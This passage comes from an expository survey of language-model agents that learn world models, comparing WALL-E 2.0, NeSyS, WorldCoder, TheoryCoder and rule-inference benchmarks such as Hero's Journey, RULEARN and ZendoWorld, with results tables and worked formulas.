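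One rule is a reminder that an object stays in the agent's hand during heating and cooling, which language models often get wrong. WALL-E's heating function tests the right condition, but its suggestion is to place the object in the appliance first. An agent that follows this suggestion will no longer be holding the object it needs to heat.

### When several mechanics change at once

Zhou and colleagues also tested WALL-E 2.0 on Mars, a harder test, again using GPT-4 and following the setup of Tang and colleagues. WALL-E 2.0 used 5,600 steps of experience, while DreamerV3 used a million. The table compares WALL-E 2.0's results with those of Induction from Reflection.

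| World | Reward, Induction from Reflection | Reward, WALL-E 2.0 | Score, Induction from Reflection | Score, WALL-E 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (ordinary Crafter) | 9.0 | 9.5 | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Terrain | 8.0 | 10.7 | 11.8% | 27.8% |
| Survival | 7.7 | 13.8 | 11.0% | 50.8% |
| Task dependencies | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| Terrain and survival | 6.8 | 5.5 | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Terrain and task dependencies | 6.9 | 5.8 | 7.1% | 4.7% |
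| Survival and task dependencies | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| All three | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.6% | 2.2% |

The survival world accounts for nearly three-quarters of WALL-E 2.0's net lead in average reward across the altered worlds. Results there varied widely between trials, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the arrow-shooting cows, since an agent that starts near a large herd rarely survives long. WALL-E 2.0 also did much better there than in ordinary Crafter, which suggests that the world suits it for reasons other than skill at learning new mechanics.

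In the three worlds with two kinds of change, Induction from Reflection earned more reward than WALL-E 2.0. WALL-E 2.0 had the higher score in two of them, where it did relatively better on the rarer achievements. The gaps in reward were between 0.1 and 1.3 points, and the standard deviations were between 1.4 and 2.7, so nine trials per world are too few to tell which method is better. However, the large gains from code rules in the terrain and survival worlds did not carry over to the worlds with two kinds of change.

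Zhou and colleagues suggest that the forms their rules take suit specific mechanics but cannot fully capture more general and complex ones. They may be right, but they don't identify what is missing, and the details of the method suggest some more specific causes.

One possible explanation is that the action rules predict only success or failure, while changed task dependencies often affect what an action yields. If mining stone produces diamonds, a rule that predicts "success" is correct but leaves out the product, which the agent needs to know. Only the knowledge graph can supply that information. Results from the two versions of WALL-E partly support this explanation. Adding the graphs raised the reward from 3.9 to 6.4 in the world with changed task dependencies, and from 3.1 to 5.8 when terrain changed as well. But when survival and task dependencies changed together, the reward fell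 from 3.6 to 3.2.

The instructions for writing rules make the problem worse. "Making a tool fails without the required materials" is true in every version of Mars, so it doesn't help the agent learn how its own world is different. The worlds differ in facts about particular blocks and tools, which the model is told not to mention, though the printed rules do refer to iron, stone and plants. The model seems to have more closely followed the instruction to write only about failure, which leaves errors like the diamond block in the example above uncorrected. If the model wrongly predicts that mining the block by hand will fail, no rule about failure can correct that prediction, and the agent has little reason to try mining it.

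Pruning may also remove rules that would have become useful later. It keeps only rules that have already corrected a misprediction, so it drops a sound rule about a danger the agent has not yet misjudged. This is probably a smaller problem, because the harness repeats the learning after every step and the model can write the rule again once the error occurs. The delay matters most when the error is fatal, as stepping into water is in the world with all three changes.

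The planner is also limited by its short horizon. It accepts any action that is possible now, even one that uses up the wood needed for the next tool. A plan can therefore fail even when every rule is correct, and this becomes more likely as the chains of requirements grow longer and less familiar.

None of these causes fully explains the result when terrain and survival changed together, where the reward was 5.5, compared with more than 10 for each change alone. Task dependencies did not change in that world, so unfamiliar yields cannot be the main obstacle. The combined world also uses different settings from the two single-change worlds, and DreamerV3 did somewhat worse there too, so part of the drop may be because the world is harder. To separate the causes, researchers would have to run WALL-E again in the same worlds with rules that can describe yields, or with a planner that looks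 further ahead.

### Scoring predictions instead of sending feedback

Two researchers who worked on WALL-E have since helped develop NeSyS, another system that combines code rules with a language model. In *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that WALL-E 2.0 returns the output of its rules as text, which the language model still has to interpret. In NeSyS, the rules directly affect which prediction is chosen. They also assess the complete next state and the reward, so a rule can express what an action yields.

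The language model starts with several candidate descriptions of what will happen and assigns each a probability pᵢ. Every Python rule then scores every candidate, normally between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning that the rule doesn't apply. NeSyS multiplies each score by the rule's weight, adds the results to get Eᵢ, and picks the candidate with the highest value of

pᵢ · exp(γEᵢ)

The factor γ is 1 plus the difference between the highest and lowest values of ln p. If the model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, γ is about 2.4. When a rule with weight 1 gives the likelier candidate a score of −1, that candidate's value falls to 0.07 and the other candidate wins. With a weight of 0.5, the value falls only to 0.24, and the likelier candidate still wins.

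Zhao and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about what happens next, using small language models and rules written by GPT-5-mini. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science, Llama 3.2 1B answered 32.3% correctly alone and 48.8% with NeSyS, before any training on the task. A baseline modelled on WALL-E, which put the rules in the prompt as English sentences, reached 38.3%. The comparison therefore confirms that small models use prose rules poorly, but it does not test the Python overrides in WALL-E 2.0.

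The contrast was sharper in WebShop, a simulated online shop with rigid page layouts. Putting the rules in the prompt barely changed the same model's accuracy (22.1%, compared with 22.2% without them), while NeSyS raised it to 80.9%. The Python rules without the language model scored slightly higher, at 83.4%.

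## Rules that depend on one another: the Hero's Journey tests

In Mars, WALL-E 2.0's large gains disappeared when two kinds of mechanic changed at once, but the combined worlds also differed from the simpler ones in other ways. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built a cleaner test, *Hero's Journey*, which keeps the task the same and varies only how the mechanics combine. In this text game, a warrior has to defeat a guardian, and what the warrior must do depends on the guardian's class (such as ranger or captain) and role (such as berserker or prophet). The agent reads accounts of earlier successful journeys, then faces a guardian whose combination of class and role does not appear in them.

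### Four ways to combine two attributes

In four of the eight tasks, the hidden rule determines which weapon the warrior needs. For example, a guardian may be a ranger by class and a berserker by role.

Under an additive rule, each attribute contributes a number and the sum is the weapon's size. A ranger contributes 2 and a berserker 1, so the warrior needs a weapon of size 3.

Under a compositional rule, a warrior's class sets the size of the weapon and their role sets its colour. Rangers need a colossal weapon and berserkers need a grey one, so a warrior who is both needs a colossal grey weapon.

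Under a conditional rule, the class determines which property of the weapon the role controls. Rangers and merchants always need a crimson weapon, and the role sets its size. Captains and minstrels always need a long weapon, and the role sets its colour. The berserker role sets the size to short or the colour to crimson, so a berserker ranger needs a short crimson weapon and a berserker captain needs a long crimson one.

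Under an override rule, the guardian's class determines the required weapon size unless the guardian has one exceptional role. For example, a ranger normally requires a standard weapon, but a chirurgeon (an old word for surgeon) of any class requires a "great" one.

Only the conditional and override forms are interacting mechanics in the strict sense, because one attribute's effect depends on the other. In the additive and compositional forms, each attribute has the same effect whatever the other is.

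The other four tasks apply the same forms to the steps of the journey. The basic sequence is to go to the shop, buy the weapon, go to the guardian and fight. The hidden rule adds one or more rituals or potions before or after the purchase.

| Form | What the rule sets | Order for a ranger who is a berserker |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Class and role each add a number of rituals before the purchase | Ritual, ritual, buy |
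| Compositional | Class sets the extra step, role sets its timing | Buy, ritual |
| Conditional | For some classes, role sets which step to add; for others, it sets the timing | Potion, buy |
| Override | Class sets both the step and its timing, but a chirurgeon always requires a potion after the purchase | Ritual, buy |

### How many demonstrations single out a rule

An agent can work out the rule only if the demonstrations rule out the alternatives. Suppose a guardian's weapon size is the sum of a contribution from its class and one from its role. With four classes and four roles, there are 16 possible pairs. Each class and each role can be drawn as a dot, and each demonstration as a line between one guardian's class and role. Zheng and colleagues require the lines to join all eight dots into one network, which takes at least seven lines and therefore at least seven demonstrations.

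The other nine pairs then follow by arithmetic. If a ranger prophet requires size 4 and a ranger berserker size 3, changing the role from prophet to berserker lowers the size by 1. If a captain prophet requires size 2, a captain berserker must then require size 1. This reasoning is impossible without connecting lines. An agent that has seen only a ranger prophet (size 4) and a merchant berserker (size 1) can't work out the size for a ranger berserker.

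If the rule is an arbitrary table with a separate entry for every pair, one pair gives no information about another, so the agent needs all 16.

Seven demonstrations are enough only if the agent already assumes that the rule is additive. They can't refute that assumption, because some additive rule will fit any seven sizes the agent observes (if contributions can be negative). An eighth demonstration would test it, because the agent can predict the eighth result from the first seven if the rule is additive. Zheng and colleagues' additive weapon task allows one such check. It has three classes and three roles, so five demonstrations would be enough to connect the values, and the agent gets six.

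The additive ritual task has no such check. It has two classes and two roles, and the agent gets three demonstrations, the minimum. Suppose a ranger prophet requires one ritual, while a ranger berserker and a merchant prophet require two each. An additive rule predicts three for a merchant berserker. But the demonstrations also fit a rule that any guardian who is a merchant, a berserker or both requires two. The agent therefore needs a reason beyond the demonstrations to prefer the additive rule.

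An agent needs far less evidence to learn a conditional or override rule than to learn a full table, because these rules allow only a particular kind of interaction. For a conditional rule, the agent must see each class with at least two roles, to find out which property changes, and each role in both groups of classes. With four classes and four roles, that takes at least eight demonstrations. For an override rule, it must see the exceptional role with at least two classes. With only one class, it can't tell whether a great weapon is for chirurgeons or for rangers.

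When attributes interact, the number of combinations an agent may have to test grows quickly with each added attribute. A third attribute with four values, such as the guardian's homeland, would raise the number from 16 to 64.

| What the rule may contain | Two attributes | Three attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions only | 7 | 10 |
| Also any interaction between two attributes | 16 | 37 |
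| Also any interaction among all three | – | 64 |

The 10 are one starting combination plus three alternative values for each of the three attributes. Each pair of attributes can interact in 3 × 3 = 9 more ways, so the three pairs add 27. Interactions among all three attributes add another 27. An agent that changes one attribute at a time from the same starting point will see only the first 10 combinations, however often it repeats them.

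### The experiment

Zheng and colleagues made 20 variants of each task, with different names and held-out guardians. They mixed the useful demonstrations with four irrelevant ones that follow no pattern. Six models played all eight tasks, and seven people tried one variant of each.

The main measure rewards success in few attempts. The agent has enough moves to try each of the n possible weapons or procedures once. If it succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency is

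(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

which is 1 for the first attempt and 0 for the last. With five possible weapons, success on the third attempt gives 0.17. (A worked example by Zheng and colleagues gives 0.42, which does not follow from their formula.) The final score, which can be called efficient success, is the success rate multiplied by the average efficiency of the successful episodes.

For the other measure, the model reads the demonstrations and writes down the rule. A language model grades the answer as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1). This grader agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

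The table shows efficient success. The "random order" column is calculated from the formula and gives the average score of an agent that tries every option once in random order, without using the demonstrations.

| Task | Random order | Average of six models | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, additive | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Weapon, compositional | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
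| Weapon, conditional | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Weapon, override | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Steps, additive | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Steps, compositional | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Steps, conditional | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Steps, override | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

People averaged 13 percentage points higher than the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, on efficient success and 30 points higher on stating the rule. Their lead in efficient success comes entirely from the procedural tasks, where people averaged 0.60 and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.30. On the weapon tasks, the model was slightly ahead (0.71 against 0.68). People who had understood the rule still lost points by mistyping names, going to the wrong place or trying things out.

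Interaction between rules doesn't by itself explain which tasks are hard. Both models in the table did well on the override rule for weapons, which is an interaction, but almost completely failed the compositional rule for steps, which isn't. On most procedural tasks, the models scored well below the random-order agent, so they weren't trying the possible procedures systematically, whether or not they also failed to infer the rule.

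These results probably understate what current models can do. Several of the models tested were small, including GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Each reply could contain at most 512 tokens, which left little room for comparing demonstrations. The human group was too small for a precise comparison.

### Success by copying

On the conditional weapon task, the average model did about as well as the random-order agent. Four of the six models scored zero for stating the rule, and the best scored 0.20.

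Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B different numbers of demonstrations, from none to twice the set needed to identify the rule. If a model infers the rule, its score should rise until the set is complete and then level off. This happened on four tasks: the compositional and override rules for weapons, and the additive and override rules for steps. On the conditional weapon task, the score instead peaked before the set was complete, then fell as the models received more demonstrations.

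Copying would produce this pattern. The task has 12 pairs of class and role but only six correct weapons, so the right weapon for a new guardian often appears in another guardian's story. If one of the weapons in the demonstrations is right, picking one at random works half the time when there are two different weapons and one time in six when there are six. The models' scores followed this probability more closely than they followed the completeness of the evidence. Copying can't work on the compositional weapon task, where each pair has its own weapon and the right one never appears in the demonstrations, so the high scores there are better evidence that models infer rules.

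### Stating a rule and acting on it

Across all tasks, models that stated the rule better also tended to succeed more efficiently, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation was 0.85 for people and only 0.36 for models on the procedural tasks.

Zheng and colleagues also had two models read the same demonstrations and name the weapon or the extra steps in a single reply, instead of playing the game. On the weapon tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 10 percentage points higher when answering directly than when playing, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 20 points higher. Efficient success gives full marks for a correct first attempt and partial marks for later ones, so a model that acted on its answer should have scored at least as high in the game. The models must have lost marks between working out the weapon and carrying out the four steps.

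On the procedural tasks, GPT-5.4-mini again did better when answering directly, by 27 points, but Qwen3.5-27B did 11 points worse. Zheng and colleagues suggest that exploring the environment helped Qwen. The scoring may also contribute to Qwen's result, since a model can try again in the game but can't when it answers directly.

Replacing the names with meaningless syllables made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-mini and slightly helped Qwen3.5-27B on the weapon tasks. Misleading common sense, which caused many errors in Mars, therefore can't explain most of the failures here.

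### Revising a guess: RULEARN and IDEA

The demonstrations in Hero's Journey are chosen to provide sufficient evidence. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to find such evidence itself and revise its guess when a result contradicts it. *IDEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests both abilities with RULEARN, a set of 300 text puzzles. In one type, the agent works out the coefficients of hidden functions by trying different inputs. In another, it finds how a reactor combines strings of letters. In the third, it escapes from an art gallery by entering a three-digit code whose digits are the numbers of watercolour, oil and acrylic paintings of a certain colour. After a wrong code, the agent learns which digits were right.

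The method of He and colleagues, also called IDEA, runs a model in a loop without changing its weights. The model writes a first hypothesis from what it can see (abduction), plans actions that test or use the hypothesis (deduction), and revises it based on the results (induction). GPT-4o solved 50% of the puzzles with this method, compared with 43% with ReAct. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the rule, it solved 66%, while people who had to find the rule themselves solved 63%. Part of the difficulty is again in using a rule. In the reactor puzzles, GPT-4o solved only 30% even when given the rule, while people who were not given it solved 68%.

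Graduate students then judged the hypotheses at each step for half of the puzzles. The language models made better first guesses. GPT-4o's was right about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for people, who often waited for more evidence. But people improved their hypothesis in 40% of revisions, compared with fewer than 20% for the models. The models found nearly all their correct rules at the first guess, and only about 5% through interaction. They often failed to detect that an observation contradicted their hypothesis.

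GPT-4o and the other models in this study are now old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. Zheng and colleagues later applied the IDEA loop to newer models in Hero's Journey, where the model revises its hypothesis after a failed attempt. The loop raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on the conditional weapon task from 0.35 to 0.50, and Qwen3.5-27B's on the compositional one from 0.42 to 0.80. Neither IDEA nor three other prompting methods reliably improved scores on the procedural tasks.

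### Choosing the right test

Some rules take more tests to find even when the agent revises well. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) used a machine that responds to some of four objects, the "active" ones. Any one active object switches the machine on under an "or" rule, while an "and" rule requires all the active objects to be placed on it together. In the tests with language models, two of the four objects were active.

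Under the "or" rule, an agent can place a single object on the machine and, if the machine switches on, know that the object is active. Under the "and" rule, every object fails when tested alone. If objects A and B switch the machine on together, the cause could be A alone, B alone, either one, or both, so the agent must test further. The same problem arises in the Mars world where a pickaxe requires both a table and a furnace, since adding only one changes nothing.

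GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 "and" trials and in all 24 "or" trials. The gap between the two rules was much larger for weaker models. The older reasoning model o4-mini succeeded in 6 "and" trials and 18 "or" trials, and DeepSeek's chat model in 1 and 11. Among people, 34 of 51 succeeded with "and" and 48 of 51 with "or". Both people and language models can therefore find joint causes harder, but a strong model can largely overcome this difficulty when there are only four objects.

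There are far more possible rules in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), which is based on a board game. Each scene contains up to seven coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids, and the hidden rule might be "an even number of blocks" or "a yellow piece on top of another piece". The agent starts with one scene that fits the rule and one that doesn't. It then designs a new scene and predicts whether it fits. If the prediction is correct, the agent may guess the rule, and if that guess is wrong, it is given a counterexample. The game ends after 30 scenes.

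The researchers tested three designs on 28 games. The first only prompts a vision-language model, the second keeps a weighted set of hypotheses in English, and the third searches for a program using concepts that the model finds in the images. Prompted GPT-5 mini and program search with GPT-5.6 Terra did best, each winning 35.7% of games. A specialised program won 92.1%, but it was given the language in which nearly all the rules were written and had a vision system trained on these scenes. People won 73.3% on a subset of six games.

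An agent can predict scenes well without finding the rule. The most accurate version of the design with weighted hypotheses predicted 80.7% of scenes correctly but won only 15.7% of its games. People predicted only 53.9% of scenes correctly, but low accuracy is not necessarily a bad sign, because a scene designed to separate two plausible rules should be hard to predict.

To measure the effect of perception, the researchers replaced the images with exact text descriptions. The prompted GPT-5.6 Terra then won 58.6% of games instead of 33.6%, and the win rate of the program search with the open model Gemma rose from 10.7% to 56.4%. The agent with weighted hypotheses improved with only one of four models. So misreading the images explains many of the losses for some designs, but even with exact descriptions, no general-purpose agent won more than 60% of games.

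The agents also chose poor experiments. A new scene is most informative, yielding one bit, if it fits half of the plausible rules. It yields no information if it fits all of them or none of them. In the games with text descriptions, the specialised program's scenes averaged 0.54 bits and random scenes 0.39. The program-search agent averaged 0.25 and the other two less than 0.2. The agent with weighted hypotheses repeated an earlier scene in more than a quarter of its proposals. In a further run of 100 games with two open models, none of the three designs solved any rule about how pieces relate to each other, or any that joined two conditions with "and" or "or".

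### Evidence from newer models

More recent models still gain from being given evidence. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) sets decision tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare, where a hidden rule determines which of four actions suits a case. The rule may add up several factors, require all of a set of conditions, require any one of them, or check factors in order of priority. The agent knows these four forms but not which one applies, and it can test as many invented cases as it likes. The rule also changes partway through without warning.

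On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9. The average score across models rose by 9.4 points when the agents could also keep the results of cases they had already decided, and by 6.2 points when the rule was kept fixed. Running more tests did not make up for choosing them poorly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tested 113 cases per task on average and scored 52.9, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tested 88 and scored 67.3.

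## The whole environment as one program: WorldCoder

WALL-E's action rules predict whether an action will succeed, but a language model still predicts most of what follows. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) uses code for the whole prediction. GPT-4 writes and repairs a Python program that computes the complete next state for any action. A planner, rather than GPT-4, chooses the agent's actions by running the program to search for a good sequence. Li and colleagues point out in their survey that such a program gives the same result every time.

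WorldCoder receives the full state as a list of objects, each with a name, a position and other properties, such as whether a door is locked. Tang, Key and Ellis assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### Two requirements

The program consists of a transition function T̂, which computes the next state, and a reward function R̂. The reward function takes a goal c, stated in English, and returns the reward r and a marker d, which is 1 if the agent has reached the goal. The hats indicate that both functions are the agent's estimates of the real ones.

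The program must first fit the record D of everything the agent has done:

for every (s, a, r, s′, c, d) in D: T̂(s, a) = s′ and R̂(c)(s, a, s′) = (r, d)

It must reproduce every recorded transition and reward exactly, so a single mismatch is enough to fail.

The program must also be optimistic. From the state s₀ in which an episode starts, there must be actions a₁, …, aₙ and predicted states s₁, …, sₙ such that

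T̂(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) = sᵢ for every i, and R̂(c)(sₙ₋₁, aₙ, sₙ) = (r, 1) with r > 0

In words, the program must predict that at least one plan will reach the goal and earn a reward. Otherwise, a program could fit the record by predicting that every untried action does nothing, and the planner would find no plan that reaches the goal. The requirement ensures that the agent always has a plan to try. Either the plan works, or one of its steps turns out differently from the prediction, which gives GPT-4 a counterexample to use in repairing the program.

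Tang, Key and Ellis prove that an agent with a perfect planner reaches its goal within L × (K + 1) actions if the true dynamics and rewards are among its candidate programs. L is the number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart. K is the size of the largest set of transitions in which, for each transition, some candidate program predicts all the others correctly but not that one. If L is 20 and K is 9, the agent needs at most 200 actions.

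The guarantee can be weak, because K depends on which programs count as candidates. A Python program can make an exception for any single state and action, so if all such programs are candidates, K is as large as the number of possible state-action pairs. In practice the agent learns quickly because GPT-4 tends to propose simple programs based on what it learned in training about things like doors and keys.

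### A locked door

One of the test tasks comes from MiniGrid, a set of small grid games, and requires the agent to pick up a green box behind a locked door. In the run that Tang, Key and Ellis describe, the agent's first random actions only turned it on the spot. The first program predicted these turns correctly and predicted that all other actions would do nothing. No plan could reach the box under this program, so the program failed the optimism requirement. GPT-4 then added a guess that moving forward takes the agent into the next cell unless a wall is there.

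The planner now found a route through the locked door. The program predicted that the agent would end up in the doorway, but the agent stayed where it was. The harness gave GPT-4 the program and this transition, and GPT-4 added a condition that the state doesn't change if the next cell contains a locked door.

The repaired program fitted the record, but it again gave the agent no way to reach the box, so GPT-4 had to guess how picking things up and unlocking doors might work. It first guessed that the agent must stand on an object to pick it up. When the agent tried to step onto the key and couldn't, GPT-4 changed the program so that the agent could pick up an object in front of it. Later failures led GPT-4 to correct a detail of how doors open and showed that the agent can't pick up the box while holding the key, much like the free-hand rule in ALFWorld. The agent learned all this in at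 most 100 actions.

The finished program contains an error that the agent never ran into. Its function for opening a door compares the door's colour with the colour of the object the agent is holding, so as printed it would crash if the agent tried to open a door empty-handed. The program could still meet both requirements, because they cover only the recorded transitions and one route to the goal.

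### Choosing which draft to repair

A repair can fix one transition and break another, so the harness keeps earlier drafts and uses an algorithm called REx to decide which one GPT-4 should work on next. REx gives each draft a score h:

h = (transitions explained + starting points with a route to reward) / (all transitions + all starting points)

A starting point is the initial state and goal of one episode. A route counts only if the draft program explains every transition in the record. In this invented example, the record has 40 transitions and two starting points.

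| Draft | Transitions explained | Starting points with a route | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 2 | 39/42 = 0.93 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 40/42 = 0.95 |
| C | 40 | 1 | 41/42 = 0.98 |

Draft A gets no credit for its two routes because they might depend on the transition it gets wrong. REx is more likely to pick drafts that have high scores and drafts that GPT-4 has repaired fewer times. If several attempts to improve C fail, REx becomes more likely to pick B.

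### Results from 2024

Tang, Key and Ellis tested WorldCoder on Sokoban, MiniGrid and ALFWorld. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent built its program over the first 50 actions, and the program also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, needed between 10,000 and 100,000 steps on most MiniGrid tasks, but it had not solved the task with a box and a locked door after 300 million steps.

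In MiniGrid, PPO received the same symbolic states as WorldCoder, so a difference in perception can't explain the gap. Prior knowledge explains much of it, since GPT-4 almost certainly knew Sokoban from its training, while reinforcement learning started with no knowledge of the game. But that knowledge was not enough to play well, since ReAct had it too and solved only about 15% of the basic levels. Tang, Key and Ellis also added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and WorldCoder learned to predict and use them. This change is much milder than those in Mars, because the rest of the game stayed the same.

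Writing the Sokoban program took about 400,000 tokens, which cost $15 at the time. After that, the agent could play without calling GPT-4, while ReAct calls it for every move. WorldCoder failed on levels with five or more boxes, which Tang, Key and Ellis attribute to the planner.

In ALFWorld, the agent received the list of facts that the text version partly hides. It usually completed the task in its first episode, after about 20 exploratory steps, and made small corrections to its program in later episodes. Without the optimism requirement, it earned no reward on any ALFWorld task. The requirement made little difference in Sokoban, because the game rewards the player for each box pushed onto a target, and random moves soon earn some reward.

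The agent could also reuse its code in new tasks. After it learned to use a key to reach a target behind a door, it received the new goal "open the door". The dynamics were the same, so it needed only a new reward function and succeeded without further practice. Just asking GPT-4 for a new reward function worked much less well, because nothing checked whether the agent could reach the reward. When a task introduced new objects, the agent needed some new experience but kept its code for moving and turning. Agents that started each task from scratch needed more episodes, and without optimism they couldn't solve the harder tasks.

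### Why one program becomes hard to repair

The more mechanics a program models, the more likely a repair is to break one of them. Suppose a repair leaves each of the other mechanics intact with probability 0.98, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them stay intact is 82% with 10 other mechanics, but only 36% with 50. GPT-4's prompt also includes only a sample of the recorded transitions, so the new code may mispredict others, and these errors go undetected until the harness finds the mismatches.

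Mechanics also share code. In the MiniGrid example, GPT-4 revised the rule for moving forward after the agent met the locked door and again after it met the key. The final version lists six kinds of obstacle. The printed ALFWorld program has more than 250 lines, including three functions for opening a container and two for heating, one of which is an empty placeholder. Before repairing such a program, a language model has to identify which of these functions the program uses.

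In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Merler and colleagues describe similar difficulties. The model must understand complex instructions, write exact code with non-trivial logic, and debug a long program using feedback from tests and trajectories. Tang, Key and Ellis suggest building a library of reusable functions, and PoE-World, covered in the next section, splits the world model into many small programs.

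Ahmed and colleagues instead gave their agent, TheoryCoder, a second level of planning. The upper level consists of general actions such as "move to", "push to" and "form rule", with their preconditions and effects. The researchers write these by hand in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The lower level is a Python transition function, which GPT-4o writes and repairs. One planner first finds a sequence of general actions that should reach the goal. For each action, a second planner uses the Python function to find key presses that produce its effect.

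This makes the search much smaller. With four possible key presses, there are about 17 million sequences of length 12. If the upper level splits the task into three parts of four presses each, there are only 3 × 4⁴ = 768 sequences to consider.

The general actions also help with repair. In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, players push words together to change the rules. When TheoryCoder formed the sentence "rock is flag", its program predicted that a rock would still be at position (9, 3), but a flag appeared there. The repair prompt gave GPT-4o this mismatch and the action's name, "form rule", as a hint about which part of the code to change. If the plan fails and the record contains no mismatch, the agent tries other general actions whose preconditions hold. In one example, it pushed a rock into some goop and found that both disappeared.

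TheoryCoder did substantially better than language models that planned directly, but people had to supply suitable general actions for each game. The Python part is also still a single program that grows as the agent learns.

### Perfect on the record, beaten in play

A program can reproduce every recorded transition and still be a poor basis for planning. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured this in board games. GPT-5.4 models wrote a Python program of a game from its written rules and the transitions in about 40 games of random moves. A program passed if it reproduced all of those transitions. A planner using the program then played against the same planner using the true game.

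This check works well for some games. In tic-tac-toe, a program that passed was correct in all 5,478 reachable states. In three less familiar board games, programs that passed were about as accurate on the states their planners visited as on random games.

The check fails when a rule rarely matters in random play but often matters in skilled play. To create such a case, Aguilar Martín modified army5x5a, a small chess-like game in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. In the modified version, if both generals survive for 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins, whereas the original game would end in a draw. Random players usually lose a general well before that. In one measurement, 27.5% of games between planners reached the limit, compared with 6.7% of random games. Many of the random games that reached it ended with equal numbers of pieces, so the new rule decided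 only 2.5% of random games. The chance that 40 random games include no example of the rule is therefore (1 − 0.0253)⁴⁰, or about 36%.

The table shows how programs with and without the rule scored against the true game, counting a draw as half a win. An even match would give about 50%.

| Program | Passed the check | Score | Loss compared with an even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand, rule missing | – | 40.4% | 9.1 points |
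| Written by GPT-5.4-mini, rule missing | 9 of 20 | 34.5% | 15.4 points |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini, all rules given | 20 of 20 | 47.1% | 2.4 points |

The hand-written program differs from the true game only in the missing rule, so it gives the cleanest estimate of the effect of leaving out that rule. The loss is larger for the programs GPT-5.4-mini wrote, probably because they also contain other small errors. All nine that passed had been tested on samples in which the rule never decided a game.

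A program without the rule was right about at least 98% of the states its planner visited. But it predicts a draw whenever a game reaches the limit, so its planner does not try to avoid getting there with fewer pieces. The opponent's planner counts that position as a win and can steer towards it. The error can therefore decide the game, though it barely affects average accuracy because few of the visited states are at the limit.

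Aguilar Martín estimates the expected harm as the cost of missing a rule multiplied by the chance of not seeing it in N random games:

expected harm = cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

Here r is the share of random games that reveal the rule. With a loss of 9.1 points and r = 0.0253, the expected harm is 3.3 points for a sample of 40 games, 1.2 for 80 and 0.05 for 200. A larger sample would catch this rule, but a rule ten times rarer would require about ten times as many games.

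### Finding the error and repairing it

The models did not learn the missing rule from examples of it. In one test, they received 54 transitions in which the rule applied and had 12 rounds of repair, but accuracy stopped at 95.9% and the rule was still missing. Aguilar Martín then found that the feedback had cut off the expected results, corrected this, and ran 12 more attempts. The models did not find the rule in any of these, although in nine they fixed everything else. When the written instructions included the rule, the models coded it correctly on the first attempt.

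WorldCoder, by contrast, learned about the locked door from a failed attempt to walk through it. That rule may have been easier to learn because locked doors are familiar, while counting pieces after 100 moves is an unusual way to decide a game. The models in Aguilar Martín's experiments had also read rules for a version of the game without the tiebreak, and they may have relied on the text more than the examples. The experiments tested only GPT-5.4 models, so stronger ones might do better.

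The error is easier to detect if the test includes the states that a planner reaches. Aguilar Martín showed this with Beacon, a game designed for the purpose. Each player has a hidden type, which determines the safe moves. Players who survive eight rounds must guess each other's type from the moves they have seen. Two players who move at random both survive in one game out of 65,536. A hand-written model that inferred the type correctly until the last round, and then reversed it, made no errors in 2,000 random games but lost all 1,200 games against the correct model. Replacing one of the 2,000 test games with a game played by a planner exposed the error.

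That planner used a correct model of the game, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't have. Such an agent can still carry out its plans, as WorldCoder does, and add the results to its record. This exposes errors that make a plan look better than it is. But as with WALL-E's false rules, the agent avoids any action that the program wrongly predicts to be useless. The optimism requirement doesn't solve this, because it is met by a single route to reward. Once WorldCoder has found a slow route, it might find a faster one only through the 5% of its actions it chooses at random.

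### Prediction and success in text environments

*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction accuracy with task success in seven text environments, including ALFWorld, WebShop and a maze. The agents can't see the full state, so each program also maintains a belief, an estimate of hidden facts such as what is in a drawer. The program predicts how an action will change the belief, turns the result into text, and corrects the belief when the real observation arrives.

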